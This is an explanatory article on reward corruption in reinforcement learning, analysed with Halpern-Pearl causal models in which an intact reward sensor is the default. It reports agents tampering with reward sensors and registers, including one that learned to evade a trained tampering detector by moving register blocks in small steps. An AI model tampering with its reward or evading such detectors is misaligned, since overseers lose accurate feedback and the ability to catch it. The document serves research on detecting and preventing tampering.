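# The intact reward sensor as the default state in causal models of reward corruption

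## Reward sensors and actual causes

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by giving it a numerical reward for its actions, and over time the agent shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. The reward sensor turns the state of the world into the reward signal the agent receives. It may be a physical device, a computer program or a person with a button. Sensors go wrong, and when the reward does not fit the situation, the people responsible for the agent will want to know what caused the error. They can study this question with a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how they depend on each other. In many such models, the default is an intact sensor, meaning that a sensor working as its designers intended counts as normal and other states count as departures from it. This idea draws on AI safety research on faulty rewards and on research in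 philosophy and computer science on what makes one event the cause of another.

### A cleaning robot and its dirt sensor

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the usual example. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might close its eyes. The paper adds that even an abstract reward must be produced by something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent able to act broadly enough could interfere with that hardware.

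In a simple example, a robot cleans an office floor and has an optical dirt sensor on its underside. At each step, the robot receives a reward of 1 if the sensor detects no dirt and 0 otherwise. Then a strip of tape covers the lens. The sensor now detects no dirt, so the robot keeps receiving 1 even though the floor is filthy.

Two rewards have come apart here. The true reward is the one the designers meant the state of the floor to earn, which is 0. The observed reward is the one the robot actually gets, which is 1. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, connect the two with a corruption function. If Ṙ(s) is the true reward in state s, and C_s is the corruption function for that state, then the observed reward is

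R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C_s, which maps true reward to observed reward in state s, turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged in states where nothing is wrong. Such errors are harder to handle than the random noise that most learning methods allow for, because they may not average out. The robot also can't find them by studying its rewards, since the reward it gets for baking cakes could be the corrupt one instead. Everitt and colleagues proved that if every corruption function is possible, any strategy's worst-case loss of true reward is at least half that of the worst strategy.

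Everitt and colleagues also count a badly designed reward as corrupt. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and lost every race. For questions about sensors, it is more useful to define reward corruption narrowly, as a difference between observed and true reward that arises from the state of the reward channel (the sensor and whatever carries its signal to the agent). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a hypothetical robot that is rewarded according to how much bleach it uses, so it pours bleach down the drain. Its reward is poorly chosen, but not corrupt in this narrower sense if the gauge measures the bleach correctly.

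Tampering requires the agent itself to influence the reward process in a way its designers did not allow for. The robot tampers if it sticks the tape on the lens, but if the tape falls there from a shelf, the reward is corrupt without any tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish interference with the reward function, usually a program that computes the reward, from interference with the information that the program receives. Tape on the lens is the second kind. They define this second kind by the relation between the sensor's output and the features of the world that matter to the task, and they allow that relation some intended variation, since a robot may turn its head. A definition based on the output's relation to the world at large would miss a robot that puts a photograph of a clean floor in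 front of its camera, because the camera still correctly shows what is in front of it.

Wireheading is an older word for much of this. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses it to mean manipulating the measurement itself, and contrasts it with exploiting a reward that correctly measures the wrong thing.

### Causal models

The question of what caused the robot's undeserved reward is about actual causation, that is, whether one particular event brought about one particular outcome. An example is the claim "The tape caused Tuesday's wrong reward." General claims, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer," call for different methods.

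Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, whose journal version dates from 2005, put such questions to a causal model. The model consists of variables, a range of possible values for each, and equations that determine the values of some variables from those of others. For the robot, three variables are enough to begin with. Dirt is 1 if the floor is dirty and 0 if it is clean. Intact is 1 if the sensor works as intended and 0 if something covers it. Error is 1 if the observed reward differs from the true one. A covered sensor never detects dirt, so it happens to give the right answer on a clean floor and gives the wrong one on a dirty floor. The equation is therefore

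Error = min(Dirt, 1 − Intact).

The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. Dirt and Intact determine Error, but changing Error does not change either of them. If someone corrected the reward by hand, the floor would still be dirty and the tape would still be on.

The equations get their causal content from how they respond to interventions. An intervention sets a variable to some value and discards the equation for that variable, while all the other equations stay the same. If Intact is set to 1 and Dirt stays at 1, Error becomes 0. A causal model in effect encodes the results of such interventions. It doesn't list which events caused which, so using it to define actual causes is not circular, as Halpern and Hitchcock (2018) point out in *Graded Causation and Defaults*. They also hold that once someone has chosen a suitable set of variables, there is an objective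 fact about which equations are correct. The formalism gives no procedure for choosing the variables.

The model's equations determine the values of its endogenous variables, while the values of its exogenous variables come from outside the model. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. In models without feedback loops, the only kind needed here, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables.

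A forest fire is the standard example. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, ML be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F be 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough to start the fire, the equation is F = max(L, ML); if the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is F = min(L, ML). An exogenous variable determines whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist drops the match. The modeller can also include the dryness of the wood and the oxygen in the air as exogenous variables, or leave them out and write an equation that presupposes them.

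The division between exogenous and endogenous variables matters because only endogenous variables can be causes. If a model treats oxygen as exogenous or leaves it out, oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire in that model. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, remarks that someone studying fires on Mount Everest might well want to include oxygen in the model. Likewise, a modeller who makes a reward sensor's state exogenous rules it out as a cause.

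### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The most familiar test of causation, widely used in law, is the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test is not enough when more than one event could have produced the outcome. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match there, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The forest would still have burned if either one had been absent, so the test wrongly implies that neither caused the fire.

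Halpern and Pearl address this by asking whether the outcome depends on the event under altered circumstances, and by limiting which alterations are allowed. Write M for the model, u for the context and φ for the outcome. The candidate cause is X = x, meaning that the variables X (usually just one) have the values x. The symbol ⊨ means that the formula on its right is true in the model and context on its left, and square brackets contain interventions. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions.

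- AC1. Both the candidate and the outcome actually happen: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
- AC2. The endogenous variables divide into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are values x′ for X and w′ for W such that two things hold. (a) Changing X to x′ and W to w′ removes the outcome: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ. (b) Keeping X at x preserves the outcome, even when any part W′ of W takes its values from w′ and any part Z′ of Z returns to its actual values z*: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*]φ, for every choice of W′ and Z′.
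- AC3. X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The lightning struck and the forest burned, so AC1 holds. For AC2, we put L and F in Z and ML in W, and suppose that the arsonist never drops the match. The forest then doesn't burn without lightning, which satisfies clause (a), and does burn with it, which satisfies clause (b). AC3 holds because a single variable has no smaller part to test. The lightning is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. Without AC3, which excludes irrelevant events from a cause, "dropping a match and sneezing" would also be a cause of the fire.

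The witness is the situation in clause (a) in which the outcome does not occur. For the lightning, this is the situation with no lightning, no match and no fire.

Without clause (b), the definition would count far too many things as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate this with a poisoning. An assassin poisons a drink, a backup stands ready to do it if the first assassin fails, and the victim dies. The backup's readiness should not count as a cause of the death. Yet if the first assassin had done nothing, the death would have depended on that readiness, which satisfies clause (a). Clause (b) also requires the victim to die when the first assassin does nothing and the backup, as actually happened, puts no poison in the drink. The victim would live in that case, so clause (b) is not satisfied and the backup's readiness is not a cause.

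*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) tightened AC2 so that variables other than the candidate cause may be held only at their actual values. We can then no longer assume there was no match when testing whether the lightning caused the fire. Under this definition, the cause is the lightning and the match together, and each is only part of it.

Halpern and Pass (2025) use this modified version in *Causality Without Causal Models* and find it the simplest to state. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several rival definitions by the philosopher Sander Beckers and his co-authors, some of which define a cause as a necessary element of a set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) still describes the Halpern-Pearl definitions as the most influential account. Halpern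 knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and settles for showing that his is useful. The choice may not matter much for a simple sensor fault. Halpern proved that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Both the dirt and the tape pass that test, because removing either one would remove the robot's error.

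### Defaults, typicality and normality

Two situations can have equations of exactly the same form even though most people judge causation differently in them. No definition based only on the equations can match both judgments. In a 2008 paper, Halpern therefore added a theory of what is normal. He drew on the observation by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that when people imagine how an outcome could have been avoided, they are more likely to change something exceptional in the events leading up to it than something routine.

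Halpern and Hitchcock developed the idea further, first distinguishing the terms "default", "typical" and "normal". A default is an assumption about what is the case when there is no further information. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A typical feature of a kind is both common in that kind and characteristic of it, as flying is of birds. "Normal" has a descriptive sense, which is at or near the statistical average, and a prescriptive sense, which is conforming to a norm. The norm may be a moral rule, a law or an institution's policy. It may also be a norm of proper functioning, a standard for how a machine or an organ is supposed to work, which a misfiring engine fails to meet.

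Halpern and Hitchcock think that people often substitute one sort of norm for another, and that this can do harm. Their example is teachers who once made left-handed children write with their right hands, as if everybody should do what most people do. Their formalism accepts whatever considerations the modeller supplies, without specifying which sort of norm should count.

In the formal work, they use "default" and "typical" for single variables. A variable's default value is the one it takes unless something departs from the norm. They use "normal" for whole situations, which they call worlds. A world assigns a value to every endogenous variable, and these values need not satisfy the equations. For example, a dropped match with no lightning and no fire is a world, even in the model where a match alone is enough to burn the forest.

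A normality ordering then ranks the worlds. The notation v ⪰ v′ means that world v is at least as normal as world v′, and v ≻ v′ means that v is strictly more normal. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if v ⪰ v′ and v′ ⪰ v″, then v ⪰ v″. The ordering may leave some pairs of worlds incomparable, meaning that the person ranking them is not prepared to call either one more normal or to call them equally normal. Halpern's 2008 version ranked every pair, so it did not allow incomparable worlds.

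A rule of thumb orders worlds by how typical their variables' values are. World v is more normal than v′ if some variables take more typical values in v and none take less typical ones. If some variables take more typical values in v and others in v′, the two worlds are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. The ordering affects only which intervention results count towards a verdict about causes, and it leaves the equations and the results themselves unchanged.

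An added clause in AC2(a) requires the witness to be at least as normal as the actual world. A candidate is therefore not a cause if every one of its witnesses is less normal than the actual world or incomparable with it. Halpern notes that the clause applies without change to the 2015 definition.

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the normality ordering to rank the causes that remain, comparing them by their best witnesses. A candidate's best witness is one such that none of its other witnesses is more normal. They expect people to be more willing to call something a cause the more normal its best witness is compared with those of its competitors. This is meant to explain why someone who could list several causes of an event usually names one.

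Their illustration is a lit match and the oxygen around it. A fire needs both, so with O for the presence of oxygen the equation is F = min(ML, O). In the actual world all three variables are 1. Without the match there would have been no fire, and without the oxygen there would have been no fire, so the plain definition makes both of them causes. Hardly anyone would say that the oxygen caused the fire. The two witnesses differ, though. For the match it is a world with oxygen, no lit match and no fire, which is perfectly ordinary. For the oxygen it is a world where someone lights a match in air that has no oxygen in it, which is very odd. The ordering is

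(ML = 0, O = 1, F = 0) ⪰ (ML = 1, O = 1, F = 1) ≻ (ML = 1, O = 0, F = 0),

with the actual world in the middle. The match's witness is at least as normal as the actual world, and the match is a cause. The oxygen's witness is less normal than the actual world, and the oxygen drops back to being a background condition.

If the same fire starts in a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the equation stays the same, but the oxygen becomes a cause. Its presence is now a departure from the default, and a world without it is no longer abnormal. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood suggested to Halpern and Hitchcock that the match might still be the main cause in the chamber, because the match changes its state while the oxygen is just there. They reply that one could represent his view by taking the system's state at some starting time as its default, which would restore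 the original ordering. They leave open which ordering is right.

A more basic objection is that this approach confuses causation with what people find worth mentioning. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the full set of conditions, and that we have no right to single out one of them. David Lewis, whose counterfactual theory underlies much of this work, dismissed such selection as "invidious discrimination". Halpern and Hitchcock accept the objection for causal structure, the pattern of dependence that the equations represent, in which oxygen and match have the same status. But they reject it for actual causation, which they see as a more specialised notion that people use after the fact to assign responsibility for an outcome. In their view, this notion would be of little use if it did not distinguish between the conditions.

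## What it is for a reward sensor to be intact

In the cleaning robot's causal model, Intact is 1 if the dirt sensor works as intended and 0 if something covers it. This is clear enough when a strip of tape covers the sensor, but for other faults we need to know what has to be as the designers intended. It could be the device, meaning the lens, wiring and circuits. It could also be the mapping from each condition of the floor to the reading the sensor would give, or a single reading, which is as intended if it is true.

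### A picture in front of the lens

Suppose someone slips a photograph of clean tiles under the robot's lens, and the robot then drives over a dirty floor. The sensor is still intact, since nobody has altered it and a technician who tested it on a workbench would find nothing wrong. But it fails to detect the dirt, so the robot gets a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0.

Whether the mapping is intact depends on what we count as its input. *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering* (LaValle, Center and colleagues, 2023) offers a notation for this. Let ω be the complete physical state of the world, and let h̄(ω) be the reading the device gives in that state. The sensor's user models only a simpler state x and expects the reading h(x). A function α maps ω to the corresponding x. Someone can create an illusion by rearranging the world if and only if h̄(ω) ≠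 h(α(ω)) for some ω.

The photograph leaves h̄ unchanged, because the device still responds correctly to whatever is in front of it. The equality fails because α(ω) includes the dirt on the floor but not the photograph. In an example from LaValle and colleagues, a receiver calculates its distance from a radio tower using the strength of the signal, which falls with the square of the distance. Its formula assumes a tower of strength 1, so at distance 2 it measures a signal of 1/4 and correctly reports 2. If someone doubles the tower's strength, the receiver still measures the signal correctly, as 1/2, but reports a distance of √2, or about 1.4.

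For a reward sensor, the mapping that matters is from task-relevant features to the reading, with everything else as it currently is. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues specify this mapping "somewhat loosely" by how an intervention on such a feature would affect the input to the reward function. Spilling dirt on the floor would normally change the robot's reading, but it would not with the photograph under the lens. The photograph therefore breaks the mapping just as tape does, even though it leaves the device alone.

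Device, mapping and reading can come apart in other ways too.

| Case | Device | Mapping from floor to reading | This reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph under the lens, dirty floor | As intended | Broken | False |
| Photograph under the lens, clean floor | As intended | Broken | True |
| Cracked casing, dirty floor | Damaged | As intended | True |
| Rare misreading that the designers accepted, dirty floor | As intended | As intended | False |

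A broken mapping can still produce a true reading. Such cases are easy to overlook, but they can be common. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) generated short programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault that initially holds a diamond. Three measurements are meant to show whether the diamond is still there. In half of the generated data, the diamond was there and all the measurements were positive, but at least one would have been positive even without the diamond. Roger and colleagues left these cases out of their scoring set. A good diamond detector and a good tampering detector would disagree about them, and either detector would be useful.

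The accepted misreading in the last row requires a looser idea of a mapping. LaValle and colleagues replace the single expected reading with a set of possible readings, or with a probability for each. For example, a sensor at position x with an error of up to 1 in either direction may report anything from x − 1 to x + 1. Such a mapping can produce false readings even when it is exactly what the designers intended.

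The equation Error = min(Dirt, 1 − Intact) helps decide which of these things Intact should describe. If Intact described the device, Dirt and Intact would both be 1 in the photograph case with a dirty floor, and the equation would wrongly give no error. If Intact described the single reading, it would be 1 exactly when the reading was true. Error would then equal 1 − Intact whether or not the floor was dirty, so Intact would only restate Error and could not help explain it. If Intact describes the mapping, the equation is right for the first three rows of the table. To cover the accepted misreading, the model needs an extra variable for noise.

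### Identity functions, ranges and conditions

Researchers have formalised the intact state in several ways, which do not always agree. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues start from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function. A corrupt reward MDP adds a corruption function C, which turns the true reward into the observed one. A state s is uncorrupted if the corruption function for that state, C_s, leaves every possible reward r unchanged, so that C_s(r) = r.

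The words "every possible reward" make this a condition on the mapping. When the photograph is in place and the floor is clean, C_s maps both 0 and 1 to 1. That is not the identity function, so the state is corrupt even though the robot's reward of 1 happens to be correct. However, a state includes the condition of the floor, so only one true reward is possible in it, and what C_s would do to the others never affects any observed reward. Everitt and colleagues note that they could equally have specified just the true and observed reward functions, leaving C implicit. That version predicts the same rewards, but it only compares the two rewards in each state, so the state with the photograph and a clean floor would no longer count as corrupt.

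The identity function also leaves no room for harmless variation. The 2021 paper provides that room by giving the relation between the world and the observation a parameter of its own. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the observation at time t is

O_t = O(S_t; Θ_t),

where S_t is the state and Θ_t describes how task-relevant features show up in the observation. The designers intend Θ_t to stay within some range, which covers such things as a turn of the robot's head, and an agent tampers with the input if it pushes Θ_t outside.

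In one example, an agent on a grid earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a certain tile. The fake stays in view wherever the agent goes, like a picture taped to a camera lens. Any such picture takes Θ_t out of its intended range. On this account, the intact state is a set of values, but the formalism does not specify how wide the set should be. For an ageing device, a tolerance band would have to come from outside the formalism.

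Everitt and colleagues take another approach to the program that computes the reward. They suppose that the user relies on "intended-RF conditions" (RF stands for reward function), under which the user hopes the program will eventually match the intended reward function. These conditions typically include that the agent does not alter the program's code or the feedback that trains it. Formally, they are a set of state-action pairs. The agent tampers with the program if it influences the program by making one of the conditions fail.

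The word "eventually" matters because the program can be wrong at first even when all the intended conditions hold. In another version of the grid, the task is to collect diamonds, but the program at first rewards rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. Some tiles flip the sign of the reward for rocks or diamonds when the agent steps on them. The intended conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on those tiles. An agent that takes a detour around the user breaks the first condition without touching anything.

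A new dirt sensor might be unable to detect pale dust until a technician adjusts it on a scheduled visit. It is corrupt from its first day on a dusty floor under the identity criterion, but under the standard of intended conditions it is intact until the robot starts avoiding the technician. A modeler has to choose between these standards to set Intact to 1 or 0 for that first day, and the choice is harder when users keep updating the reward function.

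### Reward stored in two blocks

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulation in which the intact state has a physical form. Most simulated environments deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't tamper with. In REALab, a program stores the reward in a register made of two blocks in the agent's 3D world. The agent can push these blocks or carry them away, and it learns from whatever value the register then holds.

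The stored value is the distance along one axis between a base block and an offset block. Reading the register uses the current positions of both blocks. Writing a value moves the offset block to the right distance from the place where the base block *originally* stood. If b₀ is the base block's original position, b is its current position and v is the value written, the reading is therefore

v + (b₀ − b).

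Suppose the base block starts at 0 and the program writes a reward of 3. The offset block moves to 3, and the register reads 3. If the agent shoves the offset block to 8, the register reads 8. This corruption is temporary, because when the program next writes a reward of 1, the offset block moves to 1 and the reading is correct again. Suppose instead that the agent drags the base block to −5. The register again reads 8, but when the program then writes 1, it reads 6. Every later reading is too high by 5 until someone moves the base block back, so this corruption is permanent.

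The two kinds of corruption differ only because each write is measured from the base block's original position. If it were measured from the block's current position, the next write would repair either kind of damage. Someone who saw the blocks 8 units apart instead of 3 could not tell which had moved without knowing where the base block started. Kumar and colleagues wanted both kinds of corruption because feedback often comes from people. An agent might get a person to give one false report, or it might permanently change the person's preferences.

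Kumar and colleagues measure corruption by comparing the value written to a register with the value read from it. This comparison checks only one step in the process that produces the reward. A typical REALab agent depends on two registers, one that holds the score and one that holds the reward calculated from it. If the agent disturbs the score register, the reward register can pass on a false value unchanged, much as the robot's sensor does with the photograph. Kumar and colleagues also distinguish secure feedback, which reaches the agent unchanged, from accurate feedback, which represents what the designer wants. In REALab, they assume that feedback is accurate and test only whether it is secure.

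In experiments on the platform, reported in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) noted that an undisturbed register shows no discrepancy apart from small errors in the simulated physics. They counted an episode as tampering if the discrepancy ever exceeded 10, so an episode in which the register was wrong by 9 throughout would not have counted. The largest single prize in the task, a big apple behind a locked door, was also worth 10.

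An ordinary agent that learned from the register crossed the threshold in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. Another agent was trained directly on the true rewards, so it had nothing to gain from moving blocks. It earned 14.8 but still crossed the threshold in 6% of episodes, presumably because it bumped into blocks on its way to the apples. The threshold is a workable test of whether the register is intact, but it doesn't show whether the agent was seeking a false reward. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to preserve the conditions its feedback depends on.

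### Why rewards cannot show which sensor is intact

A robot that has only its rewards knows much less than the experimenters in REALab, who know what the program wrote. Everitt and colleagues call their result on worst-case losses a no-free-lunch theorem, and an example with two states shows why it holds. Suppose the robot chooses at each step whether to work in the kitchen or the hall, and always observes a reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. If the true rewards are also either 0 or 1, four explanations fit these observations.

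| True reward in kitchen | True reward in hall | Where the reward is corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Nowhere |
| 0 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 1 | 1 | Hall |
| 0 | 1 | Both rooms |

The proof pairs each explanation with its mirror image. Given a true reward function Ṙ and a corruption function C, define flipped versions of both:

Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).

The two flips cancel out, because C⁻_s(Ṙ⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), which is the observed reward R̂(s). Applying both flips to the top row, where the sensor is intact everywhere, gives the bottom row, where the sensor reverses every reward. The robot observes the same rewards in both cases, however long it explores.

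It therefore behaves the same way in both. Say it spends n out of t steps in the kitchen. If the top row is true, it earns a true reward of n when it could have earned t, so it falls short by t − n. If the bottom row is true, it earns t − n and falls short by n. The two shortfalls add up to t, so at least one is t/2 or more. The worst strategy falls short by t, so in at least one of the two cases the robot loses at least half as much as the worst strategy, which is the theorem's bound. A robot that splits its time equally between the rooms meets that bound exactly.

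Simplicity may not break the tie, even though an intact sensor seems simpler than one that reverses everything. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether simplicity helps with a parallel problem, inferring what people want from what they do. Someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always chooses what serves it worst. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the goal and the way the person plans. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so simplicity hardly favours either explanation.

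They also found that some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as one in which a person wants exactly what they do. Their argument is only partly formal, because it assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and one can always invent a language in which a chosen explanation is the shortest. But it also applies to sensors. The shortest explanation of a robot's rewards will often be that every reward is correct, including the ones it gets with tape over the lens. Choosing the simplest explanation would then mean treating sensors as intact by default, even when they are broken.

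The no-free-lunch theorem concerns what an agent can learn from observed rewards. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues point out that even someone who knows exactly how the environment works cannot determine from a standard MDP whether a reward function has been tampered with. A standard MDP specifies which states follow which actions, but it doesn't mark any part of the world as the reward function or list the conditions the user was relying on. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, it would represent the tiles that flip the reward as ordinary tiles and the detour around the user as an ordinary route.

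The default value of Intact has to come from outside the data. Someone has to specify which part of the world is the sensor and how it is supposed to respond, and neither more rewards nor a complete description of the physics would provide that information.

### Bringing in outside information

Engineers can add this information in several forms. Everitt and colleagues suggest assuming that certain states are safe, such as those where the agent is back in the lab and its makers have ruled out corruption, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. These assumptions may not be enough by themselves, since Everitt and colleagues also proved that an agent can lose nearly as much as possible even if it knows its rewards may be corrupt and tries to maximise the true reward. This happens because in ordinary reinforcement learning the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in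 that state. If a corrupt state gives a high reward, the agent has no evidence from other states that the reward is wrong.

It helps if the agent can also learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, such as from stories or a supervisor's careful evaluation. Suppose the robot receives a report on both rooms while it is in the kitchen and another while in the hall, and the two reports agree. If at most one room corrupts reports, both must be right. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q reports and at most q false ones, the majority is right. The designers still have to assume which states are safe and how large q is.

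Roger and colleagues instead use a set of trusted examples, which people understand well enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements match the truth. Roger and colleagues also speculate about how to extend that trust to new cases. In the trusted examples, the measurements agree with each other because of the diamond. If they also agree in a new case, but for a different reason, that would be a sign of tampering. This comes close to treating the mapping as what has to be intact, since the test depends on what produced the reading as well as whether the reading looks right.

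Labelled examples may not define the intact state well enough to stop an agent from learning to get around them. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled episodes with and without tampering, and it detected every tampering episode by an agent it had not seen before. They then penalised a new agent whenever the network detected tampering. That agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and ended up tampering in 84% of episodes.

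In a simple enough case, a single outside check can show whether a reward sensor is intact. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turned the flip argument into a game for language models. One of two buttons pays a point, and a source reports the result of each press. After four rounds, the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped or the source has begun to report the opposite of every result, and the two histories are identical. Nik Khah then added one verified record of the actual result of one round. This is enough to tell the two cases apart because, under the rules, a source that starts lying never stops.

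The models, from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. Without the record there was no correct answer, but the largest Qwen model said the source was lying whenever the reports had reversed. With the record, it identified every lying source, but it also called an honest source a liar in 38% of games where nothing had changed and the record agreed with the report.

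## How a default sensor state changes the causal verdict

Suppose glare from a bright office lamp stops the cleaning robot's dirt sensor from detecting dirt, and a small plastic shield would block the glare. One evening the robot works under the lamp without a shield and collects a reward of 1 on a filthy floor. Either moving the robot away from the lamp or adding the shield would have prevented the error. On Halpern and Hitchcock's account, whether the robot's location and the missing shield both caused the error depends on where the robot was supposed to work and how its sensor was supposed to be built.

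### The lamp and the shield

Let L be 1 if the robot works under the lamp and 0 if it works elsewhere. Let U be 1 if the sensor is unshielded and 0 if it has a shield. Let K be 1 if the reward is corrupt. The floor stays dirty throughout, so the model can leave it out. The equation is

K = min(L, U).

The actual world is (1, 1, 1), in the order (L, U, K). It would have been (0, 1, 0) if the robot had worked elsewhere, and (1, 0, 0) if the sensor had had a shield. Either change removes the corruption, so without norms the lamp work and the missing shield are both causes under every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Each cause has only one witness. Changing both factors gives (0, 0, 0), which cannot be a witness for either cause because clause (b) would then require one factor to corrupt the reward without the other.

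With a normality ordering, the witness must also be at least as normal as the actual world. Each witness differs from the actual world in one factor and in K. K still follows its equation, which Halpern and Hitchcock count as typical unless there is a specific reason not to. So the missing shield is a cause if having a shield is at least as typical as lacking one, and the lamp work is a cause if staying away from the lamp is at least as typical as working under it. The table compares each witness with the actual world.

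| Default for the sensor | Default for the robot | World with a shield (1, 0, 0) | World away from the lamp (0, 1, 0) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded | Works under the lamp | More normal | Less normal | The missing shield is the only cause |
| Unshielded | Stays away from the lamp | Less normal | More normal | The robot's entry is the only cause |
| Shielded | Stays away from the lamp | More normal | More normal | Both are causes, unranked |
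| Unshielded | Works under the lamp | Less normal | Less normal | No cause |

In the first row, the specification requires a shield and the cleaning plan sends the robot under the lamp. A world with a shield corrects a fault, but a world where the robot stays away doesn't count, because the robot would be skipping its work to make up for a faulty sensor. In the second row, the designers deliberately left the shield off and put the lamp area off limits. The events and the equation are the same, but the blame moves from the sensor to the robot.

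When the sensor should have had a shield and the robot should have stayed away, each witness is more normal than the actual world in a different respect, so neither is more normal than the other unless there is a special reason to rank them. In a legal example from Halpern and Hitchcock, Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. They rank Bob's carelessness as the mildest departure from the norm, Anne's negligence as a worse one and malice as the worst. Anne's negligence is therefore the better cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but Bob's malice is the better cause if he was malicious, even though Anne did the same thing in both cases. An operator who considers a missing safety part worse than a trip into the wrong area could use the same method to rank the missing shield as the better cause.

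Norms can also permit something without requiring it. Suppose the sensor should have a shield, but the robot may clean under the lamp or elsewhere as it likes, so that entering and not entering are equally normal. Writing ≡ for "equally normal", the ordering is

(1, 0, 0) ≻ (0, 1, 0) ≡ (1, 1, 1).

Both witnesses are at least as normal as the actual world, so both factors are causes. The missing shield ranks first because its witness is more normal. Halpern and Hitchcock use a similar ordering for a neighbour who fails to water someone's flowers in hot weather. Some philosophers think that omissions are secondary causes, and the ordering represents their view by making a world with cool weather more normal than one in which the neighbour waters the flowers.

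If a shield is optional too, all three worlds are equally normal and the two factors rank equally as causes. This is the same result as applying the definition without any norms. Declaring both the lamp and the shield normal is very different from having no norms for them, because it leaves no cause at all.

People's judgments seem to shift in roughly this way. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, though only assistants are allowed to. The receptionist then has no pen to write down a message. The problem arises only if both take a pen, so the equation has the same form as the one for the lamp and the shield. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the claim that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same claim about the assistant −1.2. Hitchcock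 and Knobe found a similar effect for norms of proper functioning, the kind that applies to sensors.

The effect was weaker when Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the pen experiment with a scale from 1 to 7. The professor scored 4.05, about neutral, and the assistant scored 2.51. When the story allowed professors to take pens as well, the professor's score fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although nothing about the assistant had changed. Halpern and Hitchcock take such shifts as evidence that people judge causes partly by comparing them. In their account of the lamp and the shield, a factor's own default determines whether it is a cause, but its rank also depends on the other factor's default.

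### A flawed design that everyone followed

In the last row of the table, the designers specified a sensor without a shield and a cleaning plan that included the lamp area. The technicians built the sensor as specified and the robot followed the plan, but the reward was still corrupt. Either a shield or a different cleaning plan would have prevented this. Under the definition, though, neither the lack of a shield nor the plan counts as a cause, because both were as they should have been.

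The second pen experiment provides slight evidence of this. When both people were allowed to take pens, participants on average leaned towards disagreeing that either had caused the problem. But the scores were not far below the midpoint of 4, and few engineers would accept that a corrupt reward had no cause.

A referee objected that Halpern and Hitchcock's account seems to imply that a typical event whose absence would be atypical can never be a cause. The referee's example was a dam that holds during exceptionally heavy rain and saves a town from flooding. Dams typically hold, so the dam's holding would not count as a cause of the town's escape. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that what is typical for the dam can depend on the rain. It would not be atypical for a dam to break in such weather, even though this one held.

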